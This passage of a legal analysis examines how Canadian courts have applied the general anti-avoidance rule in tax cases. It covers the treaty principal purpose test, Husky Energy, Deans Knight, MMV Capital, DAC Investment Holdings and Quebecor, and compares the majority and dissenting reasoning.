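Côté's statement that section 245 is for unforeseen strategies is harder to accept. If it were a limit on the rule, a scheme would become safer as it became better known. People had traded tax losses long before *Mathew*, and the Court still found abuse in that case. In *Quebecor* and *DAC*, judges returned to the problem of known gaps in domestic statutes. By 2023 the Supreme Court's tone had changed enough that it found abuse in *Deans Knight*, although the taxpayer had met the literal test.

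### The principal purpose test

Canada had already changed the treaty by the time of the judgment. According to Torys' *Treaty shopping* (2020), the government proposed a domestic rule against treaty shopping in 2013, then dropped it to take part in an OECD project. That project produced the multilateral instrument, a single treaty that amends many existing ones. Canada ratified the instrument in August 2019. It changes a treaty only when it is in force for both countries.

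The instrument took effect for the Luxembourg treaty on January 1, 2020, for withholding taxes. For other taxes, including tax on capital gains, it applied to tax periods that began after June 1, 2020. Torys noted that it could then apply even to gains that had built up in earlier years. The instrument came too late for the government to use against Alta Luxembourg's 2013 sale.

Under the instrument's principal purpose test, a person loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting the benefit would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions. In *Alta Energy*, a commentary on the Federal Court of Appeal's decision, Schwarz (2020) noted that Canada's general rule was already considerably similar to this test.

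The principal purpose test is easier for the government to satisfy than section 245 was when the government challenged Alta Luxembourg. Only a transaction's primary purpose counted then, but under the new test an investor with good commercial reasons can still lose the treaty benefit if getting it was another main reason. In *Alta Energy*, the Minister also had to prove that the transactions defeated the treaty's purpose, so doubt on that point favoured the taxpayer. Under the new test, once the tax purpose is shown, the investor loses the benefit unless it is established that granting it would fit the treaty's purpose.

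Côté thought that a purpose test would most likely have applied to the creation of a conduit company in Luxembourg. A company in the same position today could still try to claim the exception by citing her judgment, because she held that letting conduits use the exemption was consistent with the bargain. But the instrument also adds a preamble to the treaties it covers, stating that the countries do not intend to create opportunities for non-taxation through treaty shopping. This gives judges direct evidence of an intention that the majority could not find in the 1999 text. Osler's *Supreme Court releases Alta Energy decision* (2021), published on the day of the decision, noted that the test's effect on future cases was still unknown.

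The Canada Revenue Agency believes section 245 can apply alongside the principal purpose test. The 2005 declaration supports this view because it extends section 245 to treaty benefits whatever the treaty provides. Section 245 also remains useful to the agency for treaties the instrument has not changed and for transactions before the instrument came into effect.

### Husky Energy and beneficial ownership

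A later dispute over the same treaty concerned dividends, for which the negotiators had included a beneficial ownership clause. In 2003 the oil and gas company Husky Energy was about to pay a special dividend. Three companies in Barbados owned about 71.5 percent of its shares, and Canada would have taxed their dividends at 15 percent. In July they lent all those shares to two related companies in Luxembourg, which could qualify for a 5 percent rate.

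On October 1 Husky paid the Luxembourg companies a dividend of $328,986,960 and withheld 5 percent in tax. On November 20 the Luxembourg companies returned the shares to Barbados, with a payment equal to the full dividend before tax. They also paid a borrowing fee of $50,000 for each loan request. The Minister assessed Husky for the other 10 percent, or $32,898,696.

The Tax Court of Canada (2023) dismissed Husky's appeal because the Luxembourg companies were not the beneficial owners of the dividends. Under Canadian case law, a beneficial owner receives a dividend for its own use and enjoyment, and assumes the risk and control of it. The Luxembourg companies had agreed from the start to pay the same amount to the Barbados companies. They had also obtained a ruling from the Luxembourg tax authorities on the basis that they were not the economic owners, so Luxembourg did not tax the dividends.

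The Federal Court of Appeal (2025) upheld the decision on September 29, 2025. The parties had used a standard agreement for lending securities, which normally lets a borrower sell the shares or lend them to someone else. Justice Goyette did not believe that anyone had intended the borrower to do either. The borrowed shares were worth at least $10.7 billion, and the lenders had asked for no collateral. She concluded that the loans existed only to move the dividends through Luxembourg.

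Her approach resembles the one in the Duke of Westminster's case, since she looked for the legal rights and obligations the parties had really created. But she used the surrounding circumstances to identify them, and this time the taxpayer lost. She also relied on the *Alta Energy* majority's account of the bargain between Canada and Luxembourg. That account helped the government here, because the two countries had left capital gains open to conduit companies but reserved the lower rate on dividends for beneficial owners.

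The government argued section 245 only as a fallback. The Tax Court held that it would not apply, because if the Luxembourg companies had been the beneficial owners, they would have met the treaty's conditions and there could have been no abuse. This resembles the reasoning that the dissenting judges in *Alta Energy* criticized, and it is hard to reconcile with *Copthorne*, where compliance with the text did not rule out abuse. The Federal Court of Appeal did not review that holding, since the government had already won on beneficial ownership.

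In *Husky Energy Inc. v. His Majesty the King*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused Husky leave to appeal, with costs, on September 3, 2026. The Court gave no judgment on the merits. Husky remains liable for the $32.9 million, and no higher court has approved or rejected the Tax Court's opinion on section 245.

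## Deans Knight finds abuse although the literal test was met

Justice Rowe dissented in *Alta Energy* because he thought the majority had not asked why the treaty exemption existed. Less than two years later, he wrote the Supreme Court of Canada's majority judgment in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), for seven of the eight judges. Justice Côté, who had written for the majority in *Alta Energy*, dissented. The case concerned a failing drug company that sold the tax value of its losses. Parliament had set a precise test for when a company can no longer use its old losses, and both sides agreed that the transactions had not met that test.

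### Why a company's old losses are worth money

Canada taxes each year's income separately. Without relief, a company that lost $1 million one year and earned $1 million the next would pay tax on the second year's full income, even though it made nothing overall. Paragraph 111(1)(a) of the Act therefore lets a taxpayer deduct a business loss from income of the previous three years or the following twenty.

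A company that never returns to profit cannot use its losses, but a profitable business might be able to. At an illustrative tax rate of 25 percent, $90 million of losses could save that business $22.5 million. The law treats a company as a separate person from its shareholders, so an investor can buy the shares of a defunct company, move a profitable business into it, and deduct the old losses from the new profits. This is the simplest form of loss trading. The taxpayers in *Mathew* had attempted another form, using a partnership.

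Parliament first restricted the practice in 1958, when it began to let companies deduct losses in one business from income in another. Under the original rule, a company could not use a loss if it had given up the business that made the loss and people who had owned none of its shares at the end of the loss year had bought more than half of them. By 1960 a tax writer had pointed out that a buyer could avoid the rule by buying one share before the loss year ended. In 1963 Parliament replaced the share count with a test based on control. The finance minister, Walter Gordon, explained that profitable businesses were buying companies that were often "shells which had nothing in them" except the right to deduct losses.

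The rule is now subsection 111(5). When a person or group acquires control of a company, the company can deduct its earlier business losses only if it carries on the business that produced them, and only from the income of that business or a similar one. Allowing these deductions encourages new owners to rescue failing businesses.

Control here means legal, or *de jure*, control, which a person has if they own enough votes to elect a majority of the board. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Duha Printers* (1998), which concerned an earlier attempt to get around the same restriction. The Act also contains a looser test, factual or *de facto* control, which covers any influence that would give a person control in practice. Parliament added that test in 1988 and used it in other provisions, but not in subsection 111(5).

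### How Forbes Medi-Tech sold its losses

Forbes Medi-Tech, a company in British Columbia, researched drugs and made food additives. In November 2007 it had enough cash to last six months, and by the end of that year it had nearly $90 million of unused losses, research deductions and tax credits. Its chief financial officer had told the board that a takeover could turn the deductions into cash at 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar, or about $3.5 million to $4 million.

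The buyer was Matco Capital, a venture capital company that had arranged similar deals. Matco needed enough power to put a new business into Forbes, but the losses would become useless if it acquired a majority of the votes. The parties took these steps:

1. In February 2008 Forbes's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company, New Forbes. Forbes became its subsidiary.
2. Matco paid Forbes about $3 million for a debenture, a kind of loan. Matco could convert it into shares with 35 percent of the votes and 79 percent of the equity, meaning the value of the company's shares.
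3. Forbes transferred its business, its other debts and Matco's $3 million to New Forbes. It kept only its tax deductions and its debt to Matco.
4. Matco had a year to find a new business for the empty company. It also guaranteed New Forbes at least $800,000 for the remaining shares, which carried 65 percent of the votes. New Forbes did not have to sell them, and Matco could pay the money without taking them.
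5. In March 2009 the company, now called Deans Knight Income Corporation, sold about $100 million of new shares to the public. A mutual fund manager invested the money in high-yield corporate debt, which was cheap after the 2008 financial crisis.
6. Matco converted its debenture just before the share offering and bought New Forbes's shares for $800,000 soon after it.

New Forbes held most of the votes until the offering, after which public investors owned about 95 percent of the company by value. They did not count as a "group of persons" acquiring control, because nothing connected them. If Matco had failed to arrange an offering, buying New Forbes's shares would have given it legal control, which is why it could choose to pay the $800,000 and leave the shares with New Forbes.

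The parties took other precautions. Under *Duha Printers*, an agreement among all the shareholders can affect who has legal control, because it can take powers away from the directors. Matco's managing director therefore had his own holding company buy 100 shares and kept that company out of the agreement. If anyone acquired control, New Forbes would have to buy back the debenture and pay Matco another $1 million.

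In the meantime, the investment agreement left Forbes with very little freedom. Without Matco's consent, it could not issue shares, pay dividends, borrow money, merge or sign contracts. Its only permitted activity was examining and pursuing the business Matco proposed. Forbes could refuse the proposal, but New Forbes would then lose its right to the $800,000.

From 2009 to 2012 Deans Knight deducted nearly $65 million, which at a 25 percent rate would save about $16 million in tax. Matco had paid New Forbes $3.8 million for shares that were worth about $5 million after the offering. Much of the remaining benefit presumably went to the public investors, who had been warned in the prospectus that the Canada Revenue Agency might successfully challenge the deductions.

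### Effective control and actual control

In the appeal courts, only abuse was in dispute. In the Tax Court, Justice Paris had decided that subsection 111(5) exists to stop a new person or group from manipulating a company's losses through "effective control" of its actions. He found that Matco had no such control because the company had taken part freely. He also thought the company could have arranged a share offering without Matco.

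The Federal Court of Appeal's *Canada v. Deans Knight Income Corporation* (2021) reversed his decision. Justice Woods accepted most of his account of the provision but replaced "effective control" with "actual control", which could be legal control or some other kind. She found that the investment agreement gave Matco actual control, since there was no realistic chance that New Forbes would reject a proposal and lose $800,000. New Forbes had looked into the fund manager only enough to make sure it was not a "fly-by-night operation". She thought it irrelevant that New Forbes might have arranged an offering itself, because a court has to judge the transactions that took place.

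Woods said actual control differed from the Act's test of factual control but did not explain how. The Tax Executives Institute (2021) complained in a letter supporting a further appeal, *Guidance from the Supreme Court of Canada is Required to Avoid Adverse Uncertainty*, that she had created a standard without defining it. A bank that insists on approving a struggling borrower's major decisions, for example, could not easily tell whether it had acquired actual control.

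### Why the rule exists and how it works

Rowe agreed with Woods about the result but thought both lower courts had made the same mistake. Each had described another kind of control instead of explaining why Parliament was concerned about changes of control. He distinguished a provision's rationale, "the why", from the means Parliament chose to carry it out, "the how". Drafters have to turn an aim into a test that people can apply, and even a careful test may not match the aim exactly.

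The specific rule against buying a bicycle back from a past customer shows the difference between a rule's means and its reason. The means is a test based on earlier sales between the same two people, and the reason is to stop people from creating deductions by passing bicycles around. Neighbours who sell in a circle satisfy the test but still create the deductions the rule was meant to prevent.

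To find the reason for subsection 111(5), Rowe began with its two conditions. The subsection cuts off a company's losses when control changes and the old business ends, which suggested a concern with whether the company is still in substance the same taxpayer. The Act also ends a company's tax year when control changes. Under other provisions, a person who obtains a right to buy a controlling block of shares, partly to avoid the restriction, is treated as already having control, and some transfers between relatives do not count as a change of control. Rowe inferred that Parliament could not be concerned only with the number of votes. The history supported this inference, because Parliament had changed the test over the years while still objecting to trading in loss companies.

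He concluded that the provision exists "to prevent corporations from being acquired by unrelated parties" who want to deduct the losses from another business's income for the benefit of new shareholders. The four accounts of the same provision led to different results:

| Judge | Purpose of subsection 111(5) | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Tax Court | Stop newcomers from manipulating a company's losses through effective control | No |
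| Woods, Federal Court of Appeal | Restrict losses when newcomers acquire actual control, legal or otherwise | Yes |
| Rowe, Supreme Court majority | Stop unrelated parties from acquiring companies to use their losses in another business for new shareholders | Yes |
| Côté, Supreme Court dissent | Restrict losses when newcomers acquire legal control | No |

Rowe also had to explain why Parliament had chosen legal control if it cared about something broader. He answered that a factual control test would catch too many innocent arrangements. A large loan to help a company change direction might give the lender factual control, even if the lender never used it and the shareholders and directors stayed the same. Legal control was a clear test in the great majority of cases, which have nothing to do with tax avoidance. He called it a "rough proxy" for Parliament's concern and thought Parliament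 could use one because section 245 was available as a last resort.

### The functional equivalent of control

Rowe then compared the result of the transactions with this rationale. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and its tax deductions were all that connected it to the drug company. Matco had also obtained by contract most of what a majority shareholder would have. The agreement required New Forbes to do its best to appoint a board of Matco's nominee and two existing officers, who would resign once the new business arrived. New Forbes still held most of the votes, but it could not change the by-laws, receive a dividend or dissolve the company without Matco's consent.

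Rowe called this the "functional equivalent" of acquiring control. He thought the company's freedom to refuse Matco's proposal was illusory, because it was short of money and couldn't pursue any other business. New Forbes could in theory sell its shares to someone else for more, but nobody was likely to pay more for a company that could do nothing without Matco.

He denied that he was replacing the legal test with a new one. Legal control still determines whether subsection 111(5) applies, and a deal that falls short of legal control is not automatically abusive.

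The government had lost at trial, and since 2005 practitioners had expected the trial result to be decisive in most cases. The Supreme Court did not defer to Paris's conclusion that there was no abuse, because he had misdescribed the provision's purpose, which is a question of law. It said it still accepted his findings of fact, but some of them mattered less under its own account of the purpose. A taxpayer who wins at trial is therefore safe only if the appeal judges accept the trial judge's account of the purpose.

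### Côté's defence of the bright line

Côté argued that the choice of legal control was itself the policy. In 1988, the year it enacted section 245, Parliament added the factual test to the Act and decided which provisions would use it. It also extended the legal test in subsection 111(5) to rights to acquire shares, but not to contracts about how a company is managed. Ten years later, in *Duha Printers*, the Supreme Court considered the provision's purpose of preventing loss trading and still held that control meant legal control. It said that any change should come from Parliament.

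A clear line is useful because an investor considering a company with large losses needs to know in advance whether the losses will still be deductible. If the answer depends on a judge's later view of many contract terms, some investors will stay away, and some companies they might have saved will fail. Côté thought Rowe's distinction between aims and means treated Parliament as unable to write what it meant. In her view, "Parliament often intends to do precisely what it actually does."

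She also thought the gap was easy to foresee, because anyone who defines control by votes must realize that people can gain influence in other ways. Following her own reasoning in *Alta Energy*, she concluded that Parliament had left the gap open deliberately.

She objected to functional equivalence because a contract does not give anyone the same power as votes. A majority shareholder can replace the directors, while a party to a contract can only ask a court to enforce it. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts (2023), lawyers who had represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in the case, illustrated this in their commentary *Deans Knight* with a hypothetical rival offer. If another investor had offered New Forbes much more money, a majority shareholder could have ignored the offer. Matco, relying on its contract, would have had to sue, and the rival deal might have closed months before the hearing.

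Finally, Côté argued that the government should have lost even on Rowe's account of the purpose. She did not think Matco had "acquired" the company in any practical sense. The trial judge had found that Matco was only a facilitator, and the investors who joined through the offering benefited from the losses. He had also believed the chief financial officer's evidence that New Forbes felt free to keep its shares. She thought the abuse was unclear at best, so the taxpayer should have had the benefit of the doubt.

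Her argument is strongest on predictability. Someone advising Matco in 2008 could have read *Duha Printers* and reasonably concluded that contracts did not count. Suarez and colleagues add that the Canada Revenue Agency had issued advance rulings on deals to turn losses into cash, which makes it harder to call the practice unforeseen.

Côté's dissent is weaker on what Parliament meant to permit. Parliament had good reason to reject factual control as the general test, because that test would catch ordinary lenders, but this does not show that it wanted to allow a deal that removes everything from a company except its losses. Côté's account of the purpose also restates the test without explaining why a change in voting control should affect a company's losses. York University's *The GAAR applied* also finds Rowe's account of the whole scheme more convincing, though it accepts that a plain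 reading would have been more predictable.

### What limits the majority's reasoning

Suarez and colleagues told businesses they could take comfort from the judgment. They read it as tying the provision's rationale to legal control, so the government would have to show that a newcomer had gained the same degree of power by other means. Rowe's long discussion of the investment agreement supports this reading, but he does not mention control when he states the rationale.

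Six months later, the Federal Court of Appeal's *Canada v. MMV Capital Partners Inc* (2023) showed how much that omission mattered. An internet telephone company stopped operating in 2009 with about $27 million in losses. After a reorganization, five of its 78 shareholders held 18 voting shares between them. The lender MMV bought 17 voting shares and 100,000 non-voting shares, giving it more than 99.98 percent of the common equity. MMV then sold the company a portfolio of loans for about US$67 million, and the company deducted its old losses from the loan income.

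The company pointed out that no contract restrained the five original shareholders, who could still outvote MMV by one share. Justice Monaghan answered that the question was whether the result defeated the rationale, which "does not focus on control". She wrote that MMV had, by any measure, acquired the company. The five could not realistically elect a new board and pay themselves dividends, because MMV could demand immediate repayment of its loans. Their votes mattered only because they kept MMV from acquiring legal control.

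The Federal Court of Appeal also upheld the government's assessment in *Madison Pacific Properties Inc. v. Canada* (2025), where the new shareholders had taken all the non-voting shares and just under half of the votes. The Supreme Court refused leave to appeal that September. In a later case about Total Energy, the Federal Court of Appeal treated *Deans Knight*, as applied in *Madison Pacific* and an earlier decision, as the governing authority on loss trading.

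The limits therefore come mainly from the other parts of Rowe's statement. The newcomers must be unrelated to the company, which helped the taxpayer in *Quebecor*, where the losses stayed within one corporate group. The losses must shelter income from a different business, so an investor who revives the old one should be safe. An ordinary lender should also be safe if the company keeps its shareholders and continues its business. Cases will be harder when a company keeps part of its old business and some of its old owners while a new investor brings in another source of income. Rowe described a "near-total transformation", but did not say how much change would be enough.

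### Whether the judgment departs from Canada Trustco

Rowe presented his judgment as an application of the existing test. He kept the three steps, left the burden of proving abuse on the Minister, and repeated that the abuse must be clear. *Copthorne* had already described a provision's purpose as the rationale behind its words.

Côté replied that Rowe could not distinguish *Canada Trustco*. There the Court had refused to read "cost" as the amount a taxpayer really had at risk, because cost was a settled legal concept. Control was just as settled after *Duha Printers*. Rowe did not discuss that part of *Canada Trustco*. If he had applied his distinction to it, he might have called cost the means by which Parliament measures depreciation, and accepted the government's argument that the reason is to recognize money a business uses up. Canada Trustco might well have lost on that basis.

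Differences in the evidence can still reconcile the cases. In 2005 the government could not identify a practice that Parliament had tried to stop and that Canada Trustco had revived. In *Deans Knight* the evidence included ministers' statements and repeated amendments aimed at people who bought companies for their losses.

Rowe's treatment of certainty is a clearer change. The 2005 judges had repeatedly cited consistency, predictability and fairness as reasons for caution. Rowe held that these principles have no independent role because Parliament had already considered them when it designed section 245. He added that the rule mostly affects sophisticated taxpayers who can judge the risk, and cited the warning in Deans Knight's prospectus. Côté answered that companies routinely include such warnings. Ding (2023) warned of a "results-driven" regime in the subtitle of *Blurred Lines*, a case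 note in the Canadian Tax Journal. The formal test survived, but judges now have more reason to look behind a precise rule, and taxpayers who rely on one are less protected.

### The case against amending the rule

The government proposed strengthening section 245 in its budget of March 28, 2023, and invited comments until May 31. The Supreme Court decided Deans Knight on May 26. A week later, Suarez and colleagues argued that the ruling "decisively negates" any justification for the proposals on abuse, because courts were already doing what the government wanted. They warned that new wording could unsettle years of case law, since the government had not said whether it meant to change the law or restate it.

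There was a good argument that *Deans Knight* had already settled whether the general anti-avoidance rule covers foreseen schemes. The government wanted to state in the Act that the rule, section 245, can apply whether or not anyone foresaw the strategy. Justice Côté's reasons in *Alta Energy* had raised doubt about this, but Justice Rowe held in *Deans Knight* that the rule is not limited to unforeseen situations. He also said that the rule balances certainty with protection of the tax base, which was another point in the government's proposed text.

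The argument is weaker for the rest of the package. The judgment did not create a penalty, give the government more time to reassess or change the requirement that tax be a transaction's primary purpose. Nor did Rowe adopt a general test of economic substance. His reasoning depended on the history of one provision, and Suarez and colleagues themselves called the result largely fact-specific. A decision that narrow did not ensure that the government would win under provisions with a less helpful history, such as the depreciation rules in *Canada Trustco*. Parliament went ahead with the amendments in 2024.

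## Quebecor, DAC and whether a gap left open is a gap accepted

A government may know about a gap in its tax law for years before closing it, and often changes the law only for the future. People who used the gap earlier can then argue that Parliament had accepted what they did. Two recent Federal Court of Appeal judgments bear on that argument. In November 2025 the court let Quebecor, a Quebec media group, keep the benefit of a related company's losses. In February 2026 it ruled against DAC Investment Holdings, a small Ontario company that had re-registered in the British Virgin Islands to avoid a tax on investment income. Both cases concerned transactions from long before 2024, so the court applied section 245 as it stood before that year's amendments.

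### What Parliament's silence can show

Suppose officials hear about the neighbours who sold one bicycle back and forth. Two years later, Parliament denies the deduction for any bicycle bought from a past customer, but only for future purchases. The neighbours could argue that Parliament would not have needed a new rule if the old law had already stopped them. They could add that officials who knew about the sales for two years without acting cannot have thought them abusive.

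This argument has some force. Parliament amends the Income Tax Act almost every year, and finance officials study how people use it, so a gap that stays open for long may be deliberate. Officials may have decided that closing it would hurt too many innocent people, in which case a judge who closes it overrides their decision. Taxpayers may also have relied on years of official tolerance. And because *Canada Trustco* gives the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt, the neighbours would need only to show that it is unclear whether Parliament objected to their sales.

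But legislatures are slow, and a gap can stay open because the sums are small, the repair is hard to draft, or officials expect to win under the general rule. A judge has to work out why Parliament enacted a provision, and a later Parliament's inaction is poor evidence of that. An amendment may simply spare the government from proving abuse in case after case. Under Canada's Interpretation Act, amending a law is not a declaration of what the law was before.

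The neighbours' argument would also mean that section 245 could never apply to a scheme officials had noticed, because leaving the gap open would show acceptance and closing it would show acceptance up to that date. Parliament would again have to repair every gap separately. In *Alta Energy*, Justice Côté did rely on what Canada knew about conduit companies, but she was interpreting a treaty negotiated with another country.

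### How DAC left the Canadian regime

A person pays personal tax at once on investment income they earn directly. If a company earns the income instead, it pays corporate tax, and its owner pays personal tax only when the company pays the money out as a dividend. Corporate rates are usually lower, so the owner can defer part of the tax and invest the difference. When Canada reformed its income tax in 1971, the finance minister said that the same tax would apply to investment income whether a person received it directly or through a private company.

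Parliament pursues this aim through a special regime for Canadian-controlled private corporations (CCPCs). A CCPC is generally a private company that is resident and incorporated in Canada and not controlled by non-residents or public companies. Section 123.3 adds a 10⅔ percent tax on CCPCs' investment income, and section 123.4 excludes that income from a 13-point rate cut that other companies receive. The government refunds most of the tax when they pay dividends.

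| Company in 2016 | Federal tax when it earns investment income | Federal corporate tax left after it pays dividends |
|---|---|---|
| CCPC | 38⅔% | 8% |
| DAC after its move | 15% | 15% |

David Civiero, who lived in Ontario, owned shares in a company called Soberlink through a holding company, Jacal. In October 2014 a potential buyer approached Soberlink. The following events then took place in 2015:

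1. On April 14, Jacal transferred the Soberlink shares to DAC, another of Civiero's companies, in a way that deferred the tax on their gain. DAC had no other assets.
2. On April 15, Soberlink's chief executive told Civiero that a sale was close.
3. On April 29, DAC re-registered in the British Virgin Islands, a step that lawyers call a continuance. Subsection 250(5.1) treats a continued company as incorporated in its new home, so DAC stopped being a CCPC.
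4. On May 14, DAC sold the shares to an outsider for a gain of $2,359,295.

DAC remained a Canadian resident because its management stayed in Ontario, so it still owed Canadian tax on the taxable half of the gain, but at the lower rate. In December 2020 the Minister applied section 245 and assessed another $239,219, about a tenth of the gain. Of this, $91,003 was the extra tax on CCPCs and $148,216 came from denying the rate cut. The Minister also charged $57,935 in interest.

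Alvarez & Marsal's *FCA Overturns TCC in DAC Investments GAAR Decision* (2026) points out that DAC's plan deferred tax but was unlikely to reduce it overall. When DAC eventually distributed the money, it would get no refund, and Civiero would lose a credit that shareholders of Canadian companies receive on dividends. The advantage was the use of the $239,219 in the meantime. That amount would earn about $150,000 over ten years at 5 percent after tax.

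DAC conceded that it had obtained a tax benefit and that both the share transfer and the continuance were avoidance transactions. The two sides also agreed on the facts and called no witnesses. The courts therefore had to decide only whether the transactions were abusive.

### The Tax Court's two regimes

In *DAC Investment Holdings Inc. v. His Majesty the King* (2024), Justice D'Arcy found no abuse in a continuance meant to escape the CCPC regime. No court had previously ruled on such a continuance, according to Aird & Berlis' *Tax Court Declines to Apply GAAR to Non-CCPC Plan*.

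The government had argued that Parliament wanted to stop Canadians from deferring tax through any private company they controlled. D'Arcy rejected this because of the regime's history. At first, every private company could claim refunds of tax on its Canadian investment income. In 1981 Parliament limited those refunds to CCPCs, and when it introduced the extra tax in the 1990s, it again covered only CCPCs. Budget documents persuaded him that the government knew owners of other private companies could also defer tax but had chosen to leave them alone. He inferred from Parliament's inaction that it had accepted this part of the problem.

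He also found that Parliament expected companies to move between regimes. The Act ends a company's tax year when it becomes or stops being a CCPC, and adjusts the accounts that determine what kinds of dividend it can pay. The official notes to subsection 250(5.1) mention a company that continues abroad but remains resident by keeping its management in Canada. DAC had given up some advantages, including the refunds and a low rate on small business income. D'Arcy concluded that it had exchanged one regime for another with "different pluses and minuses".

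The rules on changes of status are weaker evidence than he suggested. A company also stops being a CCPC when a foreign buyer takes control of it or when it lists its shares on a stock exchange. Parliament needed rules for those ordinary cases, whether or not it approved of companies that left the regime to save tax.

The history of subsection 250(5.1) could have helped DAC more. From 1980 the Act treated a company that continued abroad as having sold all its property at market value just before it left. That rule would have taxed the gain on the Soberlink shares while DAC was still a CCPC. Parliament repealed the rule in 1994, and one could argue that it knowingly removed a safeguard.

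But in 1994 companies had little reason to use the gap. Neither the extra tax nor the rate cut existed yet, so a company that left the regime would have kept paying the same 28 percent and lost its refund. Leaving became attractive only after Parliament introduced the extra tax in the mid-1990s and then the rate cut, which started at one percentage point in 2001 and reached 13 by 2012. If Parliament ever accepted plans like DAC's, it did so when it passed those later laws, and D'Arcy cited nothing from them about companies that continue abroad.

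### The appeal court's reversal

The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Woods (2026), in *His Majesty the King v. DAC Investment Holdings Inc*, assumed that the rules' purpose covered only CCPCs and still found abuse. She did not decide the government's main argument, which was that the purpose extended to all private companies.

In her view, D'Arcy should not have inferred that this continuance was acceptable just because Parliament lets companies leave the regime. Even when a provision generally permits a step, a particular taxpayer may use it to defeat the Act's purpose. She also dismissed the disadvantages of leaving, because they mattered only if they had actually affected DAC. The company's only income that year was the gain on the shares and a foreign exchange gain, so a low rate on business income was worth nothing to it. DAC had admitted that it moved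 to save tax, and it would hardly have moved if it had expected to end up worse off.

Woods said subsection 250(5.1) was meant to make the tax rules fairer for companies that move into or out of Canada. DAC had no business in the British Virgin Islands, and its continuance there was "virtually inconsequential" apart from the tax benefits. If a company could avoid the rules against deferral so easily, those rules would be "elective in practice".

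DAC also argued that if the court was going to tax it like a CCPC, it should have a CCPC's shorter reassessment deadline. The CRA normally has three years to reassess a CCPC but four years for other companies, and it had reassessed DAC in the fourth year. Woods rejected the argument because subsection 245(2) allows only adjustments that deny the tax benefit. The government did accept that DAC would probably receive refunds if it paid dividends.

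Her result is persuasive because Parliament had tried to prevent this kind of deferral since 1971, and DAC's move did almost nothing except restore it. Canadian Accountant's *DAC Investment and the GAAR* adds that Parliament required CCPCs to be incorporated in Canada to encourage people to incorporate there, whereas DAC used that requirement as a reason to leave.

Some of her reasoning is less secure. The government's only stated reason for the rate cut in section 123.4 was to make Canadian business competitive. Woods added that excluding CCPCs' investment income was also meant to prevent deferral, because it was "inconceivable" that finance officials had not been aware of this effect. D'Arcy had used the same kind of inference about what officials must have known to reach the opposite conclusion, that the gap was accepted. Fairness to companies that move is also such a broad purpose that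 almost any continuance for tax reasons would seem to fall outside it.

Her assumption about CCPCs also leaves an odd distinction. If a Canadian bought shares through a British Virgin Islands company from the beginning and ran it from Ontario, the company would never have been a CCPC. On her assumption, its owner could apparently keep the deferral that DAC lost. She left that problem for another case.

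Blakes' *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (2026) says that the judgment "sharply deviates" from the Tax Court's 57 pages of analysis. A disagreement this sharp might suggest that the abuse was unclear, but Woods did not discuss giving the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt. In *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning in DAC Investment Holdings*, Aird & Berlis expects that deciding what counts as abuse will remain difficult after the 2024 amendments.

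Woods has since retired. Wealth Professional's *Federal Court shuts down BVI tax escape for Canadian holding company* reports that Justice Mactavish, with Justice Walker agreeing, issued amended reasons that reached the same result. DAC applied for leave to appeal on April 21, 2026. As of April 30, the case was pending at the Supreme Court of Canada (*DAC Investment Holdings Inc. v. His Majesty the King*, 2026, file 42314).

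### The rules that closed the plan

By the time of the appeal, Parliament had closed the gap with rules for "substantive CCPCs". These rules tax a private company's investment income according to who controls the company, wherever it is incorporated. RSM Canada's *Tax Court of Canada finds in favour of taxpayer in non-CCPC planning appeal* (2024) notes that they should now catch a plan like DAC's. The rules took effect from 2022, although Parliament was still considering the bill when the Tax Court ruled in May 2024, according to Advisor.ca's *Court OKs non-CCPC tax planning*. They did not apply to DAC's sale in 2015.

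The new rules had no effect on the result. DAC could have argued that Parliament changed the law because the old law permitted the plan, and the government could have replied that the change confirmed what Parliament had always wanted. But D'Arcy had not mentioned the new rules, and both sides told the appeal court that it should not infer anything about Parliament's earlier intention from them. Woods agreed.

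This was the right approach, because the amendment is consistent with both explanations. The new rules also reach beyond DAC's plan to companies that were incorporated abroad from the start. Parliament would have needed them to tax those companies even if it believed section 245 already applied to DAC. The CRA had reassessed DAC in December 2020, before the new rules took effect, so the government had not simply tolerated the plan until it changed the law.

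### Quebecor and the loss on Videotron

Quebecor owned shares in Abitibi Consolidated that were worth $191.8 million in 2005 but had a cost of $1 for tax purposes, so almost the whole price would be a capital gain if it sold them. A related company, which the judgment calls 366, owned shares in Videotron Telecom that had fallen in value, and selling those would produce a net loss of $200.6 million. The group wanted to use 366's loss against Quebecor's gain.

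If a company transfers property at a loss to another company in its group, the Act's stop-loss rules generally suspend the loss until the property leaves the group. But those rules do not apply to property that a company distributes in a taxable winding-up. A winding-up is tax-free, and so produces no loss, if a parent owns at least 90 percent of every class of the subsidiary's shares and outsiders own the rest. The group arranged for 366 to fail that condition and then used its loss:

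1. In 2003 an outside investor sold its preferred shares in 366. A new group company, 9101, bought them instead of 366's parent, Quebecor Media, so Quebecor Media did not own 90 percent of every class.
2. On December 14, 2005, Quebecor transferred its Abitibi shares to 366 and received preferred shares worth $191.8 million. The Act let it treat the price as $1, so it had no gain.
3. 366 bought back those preferred shares with a promissory note for $191.8 million. For tax purposes this was a dividend, which Quebecor could deduct because it came from another company.
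4. Quebecor exchanged the note for the same Abitibi shares. Their cost to Quebecor was now $191.8 million, and 366 had a gain of almost exactly that amount.
5. 366 wound up. Its loss on the Videotron shares cancelled its gain, and 9101 received those shares.

Quebecor ended up with the same Abitibi shares, but could now sell them for $191.8 million without a taxable gain. At an illustrative rate of 25 percent on half the gain, that would save about $24 million in tax. But the shares lost almost all their value, and Quebecor claimed losses when it disposed of them in 2007 and 2010. The Minister reduced their cost to $1 and denied the losses. The Tax Court found no abuse in 2023, and Justice Goyette (2025), in *His Majesty the King v. Quebecor Inc*, dismissed the government's appeal.

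The government argued that the winding-up rules recognize only one loss for the same economic interest. Quebecor Media had claimed a $400 million loss on its shares in 366. The government said the group had counted the same loss twice, because that loss partly reflected the fall in the Videotron shares. Goyette found no such principle in the Act. A company's property belongs to the company, not its shareholders, so both can lose money when the property falls in value. The government also accepted that a company could use a loss like 366's in its final tax year, as 366 had done.

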